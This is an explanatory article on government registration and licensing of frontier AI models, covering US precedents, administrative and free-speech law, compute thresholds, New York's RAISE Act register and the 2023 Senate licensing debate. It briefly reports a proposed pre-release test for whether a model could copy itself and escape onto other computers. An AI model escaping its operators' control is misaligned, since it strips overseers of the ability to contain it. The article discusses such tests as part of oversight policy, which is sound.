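# Registration and licensing of frontier AI models

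## How registration and licensing work

Governments use registration and licensing to keep track of firms, products and activities, and sometimes to control them. Registration is a legal duty to identify oneself or one's product to an authority and file specified information, without the authority first judging its merit. A licence is permission that an authority may refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw, and the activity is unlawful without it. Since 2023, scholars and lawmakers have debated whether to apply either to frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. That year, three authors proposed a national registry for such models, and US senators discussed licensing at hearings. New York has since set up a register, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

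A registrant may act once it has filed, but a licence applicant must wait for the authority's approval. If the office is short of staff and leaves filings unread for six months, the delay holds up the licence applicant but not the registrant.

In ordinary usage the two words overlap a good deal. Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, uses "registration" for any formal requirement that a person, firm or good be known to a government agency before it can take part legally in a jurisdiction. The purpose, on this account, is what the political scientist James Scott called legibility: early states mapped land and imposed fixed surnames so that they could tax people. But Hadfield's examples also include the registers of doctors and lawyers, and a state can remove a doctor from the register as a punishment, which makes that register a licence in all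 but name. American statute law is no tidier. The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" to include a permit, a certificate, a "registration" or any "other form of permission". So the label on a scheme settles very little, and it is better to ask four questions about it:

1. What does it cover: a firm, a product or an activity?
2. What must the applicant file?
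3. Can the authority refuse?
4. What happens to someone who never registered or never got permission, or who has lost it?

The third question separates registration from licensing. The fourth matters just as much in practice, because a filing requirement without a penalty is effectively voluntary.

### Three familiar schemes

Company registration requires little information. A business gives the state an address and names an agent, a person authorised to accept legal papers on its behalf. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) treat this as the first step in holding a company to account, because a lawsuit begins when somebody delivers papers to the right person, and the register shows who that is. This purpose does not require an official to judge whether the business is a good idea. Much of the pressure to register comes from other people. Hadfield points out that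 a firm's capacity to sue and be sued depends on its registration, and a bank faces penalties if it opens an account for a business without checking that the business is registered.

The US select agent programme requires far more. It covers the possession, use and transfer of 63 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. Congress laid the groundwork for it in 1996, after a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretences, and strengthened it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments* prohibits anyone from holding a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. Officials review each application and may inspect the laboratory before granting approval. The FBI also runs a records check, which can bar an organisation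 from registering or a person from handling the material, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

Registration with the Federal Select Agent Program is a licence in all but name. In 2024 the programme had 230 registered entities and carried out 196 inspections. It reports that there were 8,902 active FBI assessments of individuals that year, and that 18 people were refused access. That is about one in 500, but the rate is a poor measure of how much the check achieves, because people who expect to fail have good reason not to apply. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose all or part of its registration, and the programme can refer the case for civil or criminal penalties.

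Pesticide registration followed the same path more slowly, changing from a filing duty into an approval system over 25 years while keeping its name. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 required makers to register their products with the Department of Agriculture, but the department could neither reject an application nor cancel a registration. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (Fisher, Winik and colleagues, 1994) recounts that a maker whose product did not comply with the statute could still demand a "registration under protest". Congress gave the department both powers in 1964. In 1972 it directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had taken over the work, not to register pesticides that caused unreasonable adverse effects on the environment.

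Pesticide registration in the United States is a form of licensing, and the EPA's *Summary of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* says that pesticides must be "registered (licensed)". Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, nobody may sell an unregistered pesticide, with a few exceptions. The applicant files the label, the complete formula and, if the EPA asks, a full description of the tests behind its claims. The EPA must publish guidelines on the data it will require, and for a new active ingredient it must give the public 30 days to comment. It must register a product that, among other criteria, will do its job without unreasonable adverse effects on the environment, and it may not refuse because the product is inessential. If the product fails, the agency must give its reasons and their factual basis, and the applicant has 30 days to correct the problems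 before a refusal. The agency can also require label changes as a condition of approval, and it can later suspend or cancel a registration, according to the EPA's *About Pesticide Registration*.

Hadfield cites pesticide registration as a precedent for registering AI models, and McKernon and colleagues cite the select agent programme. Both examples show that governments commonly keep registers of risky things, but in both cases the government can also refuse approval. The registry that McKernon and colleagues want would have no licensing requirement or mandatory standards, and company registration is a fair precedent for that. The pesticide and select agent examples also give some support to people who worry that a register with few requirements will gain more over time, although two cases don't establish a general pattern.

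### What American law asks of a licensing agency

A licensing authority can refuse applicants, so it has to justify itself in ways that a registry mostly does not. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the obstacles a US agency would face in licensing AI models. Mark and Scher think such licensing is sound policy, so they have no motive to exaggerate the obstacles.

The agency first needs legal authority from Congress, because the U.S. Code bars federal agencies from issuing rules or imposing sanctions outside the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to them. The Supreme Court has tightened this limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political significance, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer.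 Mark and Scher concluded in September 2025, nine months before the Commerce Department acted, that no existing agency had the power to restrict frontier models in general.

Requiring developers to report takes less legal authority than requiring them to hold a licence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher accept that the Act might let the government demand reports of large training runs, but they doubt that it would let the government block a model's release.

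An agency that licenses models has to write down the criteria a model must meet, support them with evidence and apply them consistently. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of review*, courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The agency must also publish its draft rules, take public comments and respond to them. For a significant rule, Mark and Scher count up to 90 days of White House review, then 30 to 60 days of comment (180 for complex rules), then up to 90 more days of review. If both reviews run to full length, the process takes seven months to a year, not counting drafting. Congress can waive much of this, and there are exceptions for emergencies and for military or foreign affairs. Without a waiver, an agency could easily finish its rule for one generation of models after the next has come out.

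The U.S. Code also requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time. Before an agency withdraws a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. All these duties bind only federal agencies, and a state that sets up its own register or licence follows its own administrative law.

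Licensing also faces a free speech objection. American courts are deeply suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that block speech before it is published. If software is speech, or if the text that a model produces is speech, then requiring a licence to release a model looks like a prior restraint. In the leading example, from the 1990s, the government required a licence under arms-export law for an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, Daniel Bernstein, sued, and a federal district court agreed that the program was a form of speech. Courts do allow some licensing of expression, but according to Mark and Scher, they require the government to set clear standards, decide promptly, allow access to a judge, and bear the burden of justifying each refusal.

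Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for models could survive a First Amendment challenge. They argue that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are instructions to a machine, and that no human reads them to learn what another human thinks. They also report the critics' best reply, which is that a mandatory safety test is a test of a model's output, and a developer passes it by changing that output. A judge who agreed with the critics would probably require the government to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. The Supreme Court has not ruled on software as speech or on the output of language models, so the question remains open. Simple registration raises fewer of these problems because developers don't have to wait for permission to publish, although a duty to disclose can raise speech questions of its own.

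### Why AI models are hard to place

The pesticide test works because a pesticide has a purpose. Fisher and colleagues explain that the statute defines a pesticide as a substance intended to kill or repel pests, so the EPA can ask whether it does this without doing too much else. A frontier model has no such purpose. The same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about viruses, and other firms build products on it that its developer never thought of. Hadfield calls the range of uses apparently limitless. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, lawmakers mostly tried to regulate the uses and not the model. Hadfield objects to this by analogy with electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it.

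Regulation is also difficult because most knowledge about a frontier model is held by the firm that made it. A regulator can buy a car, crash it into a wall, and use published physics and engineering to interpret the results. Frontier models, however, are too expensive for university researchers to reproduce, and trade-secret law covers the methods and training data. Outsiders can query a model over the internet, but they cannot see which filters the developer has applied or easily tell whether the model has changed recently. The tests are immature too. Hadfield describes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, as largely ad hoc and constantly changing.

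An agency that refused to license a model because of a test with no settled method would have a hard time showing a court that the refusal was not arbitrary. Hadfield proposes starting with registration, because governments need information before they can write sensible standards and registration would provide it. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate after a disaster, as the US did with aviation after a mid-air collision in 1956, and warn that this may be too late with a sufficiently capable AI system. Much of this disagreement depends on whether people will be able to recover from the first serious failure. If they will, learning first and restricting later is the less burdensome course. If not, a register would record which model caused the failure but would not have prevented it.

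### Training compute

A registration or licensing law has to define which models it covers. Because the models legislators care about most do not exist yet, the law cannot list them by name, the way the select agent programme lists organisms. A common substitute is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For example, a law could cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

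The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often fragments of words, that it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

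Training a model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, which is just above a threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations, which is just below it. The model would reach the threshold at a little under 17 trillion tokens.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a rule will apply. That is a large part of the method's appeal to lawmakers. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold. Developers also continue training a model after the main run to improve its reasoning or behavior,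 and lawmakers have to decide whether that compute counts. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers report it along with the compute from the main run.

Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but not an equally capable model that a firm had found a way to train with half as many, or 6 × 10^25.

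## The 2023 proposal for a national registry and the registers now in law

The idea of a national register for frontier models goes back to July 2023. In a short essay, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments should find out who was building such models before deciding what rules to apply to them. The largest model available at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, and governments knew only what OpenAI had chosen to disclose about it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the essay. Tim O'Reilly founded a technology publishing company.

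### The proposal step by step

A government would first set a threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities, based on both a model's size (its parameters or training compute) and what it could do. The register would have been almost empty at first, and the next generation of models would have filled it. In the 2026 restatement, Hadfield explains that the three authors set the threshold where the government's knowledge ended and did not claim that danger began there.

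The developer of a model above the threshold would file a confidential description of the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The developer would not have to hand over the model or the data, pass a test or meet a safety standard. An inadequate or deceptive filing would bring substantial penalties, at minimum the loss of registration.

Losing registration would have serious consequences because Hadfield and colleagues also proposed making it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. The ban would apply to the developer and to anyone who buys the model's services, whether a company, an individual or a government. For example, a hospital choosing an AI system to write up its notes would ask the supplier for proof of registration, much as an employer checks that a new hire may legally work.

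This leaves much of the policing to customers. It also reaches foreign developers with no office in the country, because their customers there are subject to the law, but it does little about developers with no customers. The authors expected nearly all compliance to come from people who meant no harm, and thought the register would expose those who evaded it. But evaders stand out only if somebody notices their models. Customers would probably notice an unregistered model on sale, but a firm could quite possibly train and use one in private without anyone noticing.

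The 2024 report by McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield among its authors, turned the essay's proposal into a specification. Developers would file before deployment, check their entries twice a year, and pay a percentage of annual turnover if they failed to comply. To limit the paperwork, a developer could group its models into families and keep up entries only for the most capable ones. In the 14 months between the essay and the report, the information required grew from four kinds to eleven, including the hardware used, the security around the model, any evaluation results, and how the developer monitors the model after release. A careful developer already has most of this information, so the longer list is a modest burden.

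### Suspension as an off-switch

Hadfield adds a use for the register that the 2023 essay did not spell out. If buyers must check that a model is registered, the government can quickly halt its deployment by suspending the registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". A customer's software might check the register every time it sends the model a request, and a commercial customer that ignored a suspension would risk a penalty. Hadfield gives the example of using the switch when one developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet evaluated. Presumably the government might then suspend models whose makers had done nothing wrong.

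If the government can suspend a registered model because it is dangerous, the register amounts to a licensing scheme in which every developer receives a licence automatically on filing and the government can take it back. Such a suspension requires a judgement about the model's safety, and it makes an activity unlawful that was lawful the day before. Under the 2023 essay, a developer could lose its registration for a bad filing, which an official could judge without having any view on whether the model was safe.

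That is still much lighter than an ordinary licence. A developer can launch without waiting for approval, and the government has to act, and give its reasons, if it wants to stop the launch. But an official must later decide how dangerous a model has to be before it is suspended, and which test would show that. With no settled tests, the official would have to improvise an answer, probably in a hurry. By then hospitals and banks might depend on the model, so suspending it by mistake would harm people who had no part in the decision.

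The switch also does not reach a business that downloads a model with published weights and runs it on its own computers, because there is no supplier to cut the business off. Hadfield leaves open whether such a business should have to check the register, and notes that open-weight models at the time were considerably smaller than GPT-4. The size difference is a much weaker reason for leaving the question open now than when Hadfield wrote.

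### New York's register

New York has enacted its own register, with no provision for switching it off. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act is Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), runs the register. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire seven weeks before the portal opened, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight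 office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

The Act requires "large frontier developers" to register. The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines these as firms that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The firm and its affiliates must also have had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers that meet only the compute condition need not register, but they must still report serious safety incidents and publish some basic facts about each frontier model they release. The Act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

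The filing itself is short. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the firm gives:

- its name and every name it trades under;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its owners, meaning anyone with 5% or more of a private company (including those who held such a stake in the past five years) or 50% or more of a listed one;
- three contacts, the first of whom answers questions from the government.

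A firm renews the filing every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially. The firm could complete this list without naming any model, but DIGIT may ask for more because the statute also requires "all the information required by the office".

The firms on the register share the cost of running the scheme "pro rata" instead of paying a fixed fee. The statute doesn't specify whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares based on size.

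A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current filing. If it does, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and collect any unpaid charges. That comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.07% of revenue for a firm at the $500 million line. McKernon and colleagues want fines based on revenue, which at a 1% rate would cost the same firm $5 million. New York's attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to submit a document that the Act requires. Failing to register arguably counts as such a violation, and the larger penalty would give developers a stronger reason to file than the daily fine.

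DIGIT has no express power to refuse a registration. The ban applies to a firm that has not filed, and the firm does the filing itself. The office could presumably return an incomplete form, but nothing in Article 44-B lets it reject a firm because its models are dangerous, or remove a firm from the register later. Judged by whether the authority can refuse, this is registration in the strict sense, unlike pesticide registration in the United States.

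Spangler reports that in September 2026 Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". DIGIT can make rules for carrying out the Act and for further reporting or publication, so a kill switch would probably need another statute. The federal government may also challenge the register. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation.

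### What New York left out of the 2023 proposal

| | 2023 proposal | New York's register |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the register | Models above the threshold | Large frontier developers |
| What the developer files | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
| Who can see it | Mainly the government | Anyone can see the list of filers, without their contacts |
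| Loss of registration | For inadequate or deceptive filing | No express power |
| Duty on buyers | Not to use an unregistered model | None clearly stated |
| Penalty for not registering | Substantial, no figure given | $1,000 a day plus unpaid charges |

New York does collect information about models, but through other requirements. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it releases a frontier model, a report on the model's intended uses with summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with DIGIT, the developer must also submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

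The Act exempts both these internal-use assessments and incident reports from the state's public records law, so they stay confidential. It has no specific exemption for the registration filing. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

A New York official would learn little from the required reports about how a model was trained, because none of them has to include the model's size, training data or training compute, which were central to the 2023 proposal. The missing compute figure is a particular problem because the Act applies only above 10^26 operations. Each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed that threshold, and it doesn't have to show DIGIT the calculation. DIGIT could probably fix this with a rule, since the Act lets it consider further reporting requirements.

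New York's law also omits the duty on buyers almost entirely. The ban names only large frontier developers, but the clause on daily fines refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that Article 44-B does not define. The argument that a bank running its customer service on a frontier model "operates" it, and so could be fined, looks weak because the clause punishes the lack of a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large developers. Without a duty on buyers, New York also lacks the mechanism that would make an off-switch work.

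### Why register firms

There is a serious argument for New York's choice to register firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers, with less emphasis on particular models or uses. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office.

Much of their case is that training compute is a poor predictor of what a model can do. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it that September, at about the same time as OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more computation on each question. A law that counts only training compute does not account for that extra computation. The much smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models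 at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Training compute is also hard to count. Developers train models on text that other models have generated, and lawmakers have to decide whether the compute spent generating it belongs in the total. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved point, the repeated work may be counted once or twice. A harder case arises if a model above the threshold helps to invent a training method that needs less compute, and its developer uses that method to build a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers can answer such questions, but they expect states to answer them differently and developers to aim just below the threshold.

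Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from the properties of any one model. A developer may guard its research secrets poorly, for instance, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Regulators already supervise whole firms in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that AI rules might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a set amount.

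This is a strong case against relying on a compute threshold alone, but a weaker one against keeping a list of models. If a frontier model causes harm, investigators will want to know which model it was, when the developer released it and what the developer knew about it. They can use a register of firms to find out whom to ask. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for a list of models, since they accept that a law covering firms can include some requirements about models. A spending test would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

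New York's test combines revenue and compute. In the 2026 amendment, the legislature replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but a firm must still have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory that spent billions of investors' dollars on training and had nothing yet to sell would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested spending test but would not have to register in New York.

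### Testing the 10^26 threshold

On December 4, 2026, less than a month before the Act takes effect, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures relevant to the threshold. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

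New York's law almost certainly covers Anthropic, because it counts compute broadly and a developer needs only one qualifying model to fall under it.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. So if Kaplan's figures cover only the main run, some of the Claude models may exceed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that later training took 10 to 20% of a model's total. If a model's main run used 8.5 × 10^25 operations and later training was 10% of the total, the total would be 8.5 × 10^25 ÷ 0.9, or about 9.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. At 20%, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^26, and the model would be covered.

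A developer meets the compute condition for registration if it has trained or begun to train even one model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it ever releases that model. Kaplan wrote "most", which suggests that at least one Claude model is above that threshold, and one would be enough for Anthropic to meet the condition.

The threshold does limit the reach of the duties attached to each model. The Act requires a report on release, with summaries of risk assessments, only for a frontier model, defined as one above 10^26 operations. If Kaplan's figures are complete and the Act had applied throughout 2026, Anthropic could have released most of that year's Claude models without filing or publishing anything about them under those provisions. A register of models with the same threshold would have left them out too. New York avoids that gap in its register by registering firms,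 and Kaplan's figures are strong evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's view. They also suggest that a company could in future reach the frontier without ever crossing 10^26 operations, in which case it would not have to register, whatever its revenue.

### The European Union and China

The European Union instead requires developers to notify it of individual models. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the criterion for the most capable class, or once the developer knows that it will. The law presumes that a model belongs in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's figure, so it may well cover Claude models that New York's definition leaves out. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model, but the classification brings other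 duties. China has a similar-looking filing system for public generative AI services, but it works quite differently. The government's interim measures of 2023 require a security assessment as well as a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Hadfield describes a draft Chinese security standard from 2024 under which a model must answer a set share of questions from a standard bank "correctly", and refers to the process as the licensing of AI models, which is accurate because a model can fail.

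## Licences for frontier models and the objection that they shut out competitors

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. This was a much stronger measure than the national register that Hadfield and colleagues proposed two months later. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman wanted the agency to be able to revoke licences, and wanted models to pass specific safety tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results.

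Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He thought the models of 2023 did not need licensing. He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He wanted start-ups, academic researchers and open-source developers to be exempt.

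Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to adopt "precision regulation", which would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said "I don't think so", and on licences she said only that some tools might potentially need one. Later, pressed by Senator Cory Booker, she agreed that she could imagine a specialised agency. The two companies were therefore closer than their opening statements suggest, but Altman still wanted the rules to depend on what a model can do, while Montgomery wanted them to depend on how people use it. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out a problem with regulating uses, which is that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

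The third witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, favoured a licence modelled on drug approval, in which the developer has to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. But he warned that heavy rules could keep out "the little players" while achieving nothing else. Senator Josh Hawley doubted the idea, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate and that he would rather let injured people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade.

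Altman no longer showed the same enthusiasm when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Hawley nonetheless joined the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing a licensing body in September 2023. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, outlined a law but was not itself a bill. It covered companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes such as facial recognition.

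To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models. It would also need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. An independent oversight body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and incidents. It would work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with their own enforcement powers. The two senators tried to address Hawley's worry about industry capturing agencies by including strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, and they also kept the right to sue that he favoured.

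The senators' framework was broader than what Altman had asked for, and it gave anyone worried about competition more reason to object. It covered models like GPT-4, which was already on sale, and facial recognition software, which many small companies make. It contained no compute threshold and no exemption for small firms, and it did not specify the grounds on which the licensing body could refuse an applicant.

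### Licensing training or licensing release

A licensing law must also specify when a developer needs permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares two options. Under a deployment licence, a developer may train a model freely but needs permission to release it widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. To get and keep the licence, the developer must show that it meets safety standards. Under a development licence, the developer needs permission before building the model.

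The case for a development licence is that a model can do harm before its release. Outsiders may steal it, or an employee may leak it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Developers also use new models internally and test them on small groups, so the boundary between development and deployment is blurry. Some developers may never release a model, and instead use it to invent things to sell. The licence could therefore require good security and safe working practices from the start.

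The drawback of a development licence is that officials have no model to test, so they have to judge the developer's plans, staff and security, which leaves more to their discretion. With a deployment licence, they can at least test the actual product. The timing of a development licence is also bad for a new company, which would need the government's permission before it had anything to show investors.

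Anderljung and colleagues, who included Hadfield and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They did not recommend it for the models of 2023.

### How a licence could shut out competitors

The simplest version of the competition objection is that the fixed costs of getting a licence weigh more heavily on small firms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a licence costs every applicant $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in $5 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $50 million. The smaller firm may have to give up a product or find another investor.

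Waiting for a licence also costs money. If the small firm spends $4 million a month on salaries and computers, a ten-month review costs it another $40 million before it can sell anything. Meanwhile, an established competitor keeps selling last year's model.

Where the criteria are vague, officials have more discretion and applicants have to guess what will satisfy the agency. A company with former officials on its staff will probably guess better. Investors may also avoid a start-up if an official could refuse to license its only product for unpredictable reasons.

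Established firms can influence the licensing criteria. An agency short of technical staff will naturally ask the leading developers how to test a model, and they will describe the tests they already run. The resulting criteria can favour those developers even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, a rule that requires a large internal red team may be sensible for OpenAI but impossible for a company of 30 people that has found another way to make its model safe.

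*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reviews the case for licensing AI, alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, is also a co-author. The paper cites research from other industries showing that licensing can raise costs and make entry harder. In one study of drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, the median cost of bringing a product to market was $1.141 billion. Another study found that novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. Some studies of licensed occupations also suggest that each further tightening of the requirements improves the service less than the one before.

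These findings make the objection plausible, but they don't measure how a licence affects AI companies. The drug figure is an estimate of all research and development spending, which would be large even if approval were free. Guha and colleagues' conclusion about AI is a forecast that licensing "may be prohibitively costly for smaller developers".

The fixed cost probably also matters less at the frontier than in the example above. Altman told the Senate that few companies would be able to train the most capable models anyway, because of the resources required. For a firm that spends $1 billion on training (again an invented figure), a $10 million licence would add 1% to the bill. The firm's low revenue would not matter if investors had already paid for the computers. Delay and discretion look like more serious problems for such a firm. If training gets much cheaper, though, the fixed cost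 will start to matter again. At $50 million a run, the same licence would add 20%.

Guha and colleagues were at least as worried about whether licensing would work. They point out that a model with no single purpose is difficult to test, and that developers update their models all the time, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It had approved 950 of them by August 2024, and has begun to explore approving a range of future changes in advance. So governments can license AI products, at least those with a narrow medical purpose. The FDA's speed is less encouraging, since its median review of a standard drug application still took 10.1 months in 2018.

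The other practical worry is that developers, particularly those abroad, will evade licensing. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, based much of their 2023 paper *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* on this worry. They argued that a licence helps only if it keeps powerful models away from people who would misuse them, and that this becomes hopeless as training gets cheaper and know-how spreads. They also thought that concentrating AI in a few companies would create a new danger, because if thousands of products depended on the same two or three models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it.

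Know-how does spread in the long run, but a licence could still delay it. Anderljung and colleagues count about seven months between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3 in 2020 and DeepMind's development of a stronger model. Whether a delay of that length is worthwhile depends on how people use it. Seven months might be enough to fix the software flaws that a new model can find, but it would be far too short to prepare for a new kind of biological weapon.

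### Sparing small firms

The usual reply to the competition objection is to exempt small firms. Altman suggested this himself when he told the Senate that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. New York's register exempts firms below a $500 million revenue threshold. Under such an exemption, the $50 million firm in the example would pay nothing.

The threshold answers much of the objection, but a growing firm eventually reaches it. For a firm with $500 million in revenue, the $10 million licence costs 2% of revenue, ten times the share that a firm with $5 billion pays. A company just below the threshold therefore has a reason to stay there, or to sell itself to a competitor that already holds a licence. Legislators could make the change less abrupt by phasing the duties in.

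Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, are harder to accommodate. If the threshold depends on revenue, many of them fall below it because they give their models away. If it depends on compute or capability, they need a licence whose conditions they may be unable to meet. A developer can't monitor how people use downloaded copies, and neither withdrawing the licence nor Hadfield's off-switch would affect those copies. A law could relax the conditions for open-weight models, but some of the most dangerous models could then qualify for the relaxed conditions.

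Exempting small firms also creates a safety risk. Guha and colleagues discuss a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have licensed only dominant platforms, and note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. A threshold based on market size would have missed the company just when licensing mattered most. Altman's capability threshold avoids that mistake, but it requires a licence from even a small firm if its model is sufficiently capable. No threshold can exempt every small firm and also catch every dangerous model, so legislators have to decide which of the two matters more.

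### The export licence of June 2026

The US imposed a licence requirement for frontier models through export law, without published criteria, ten days after the White House had ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to advanced models before release, for a security review of up to 30 days. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the order expressly stated that it created no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting requirement.

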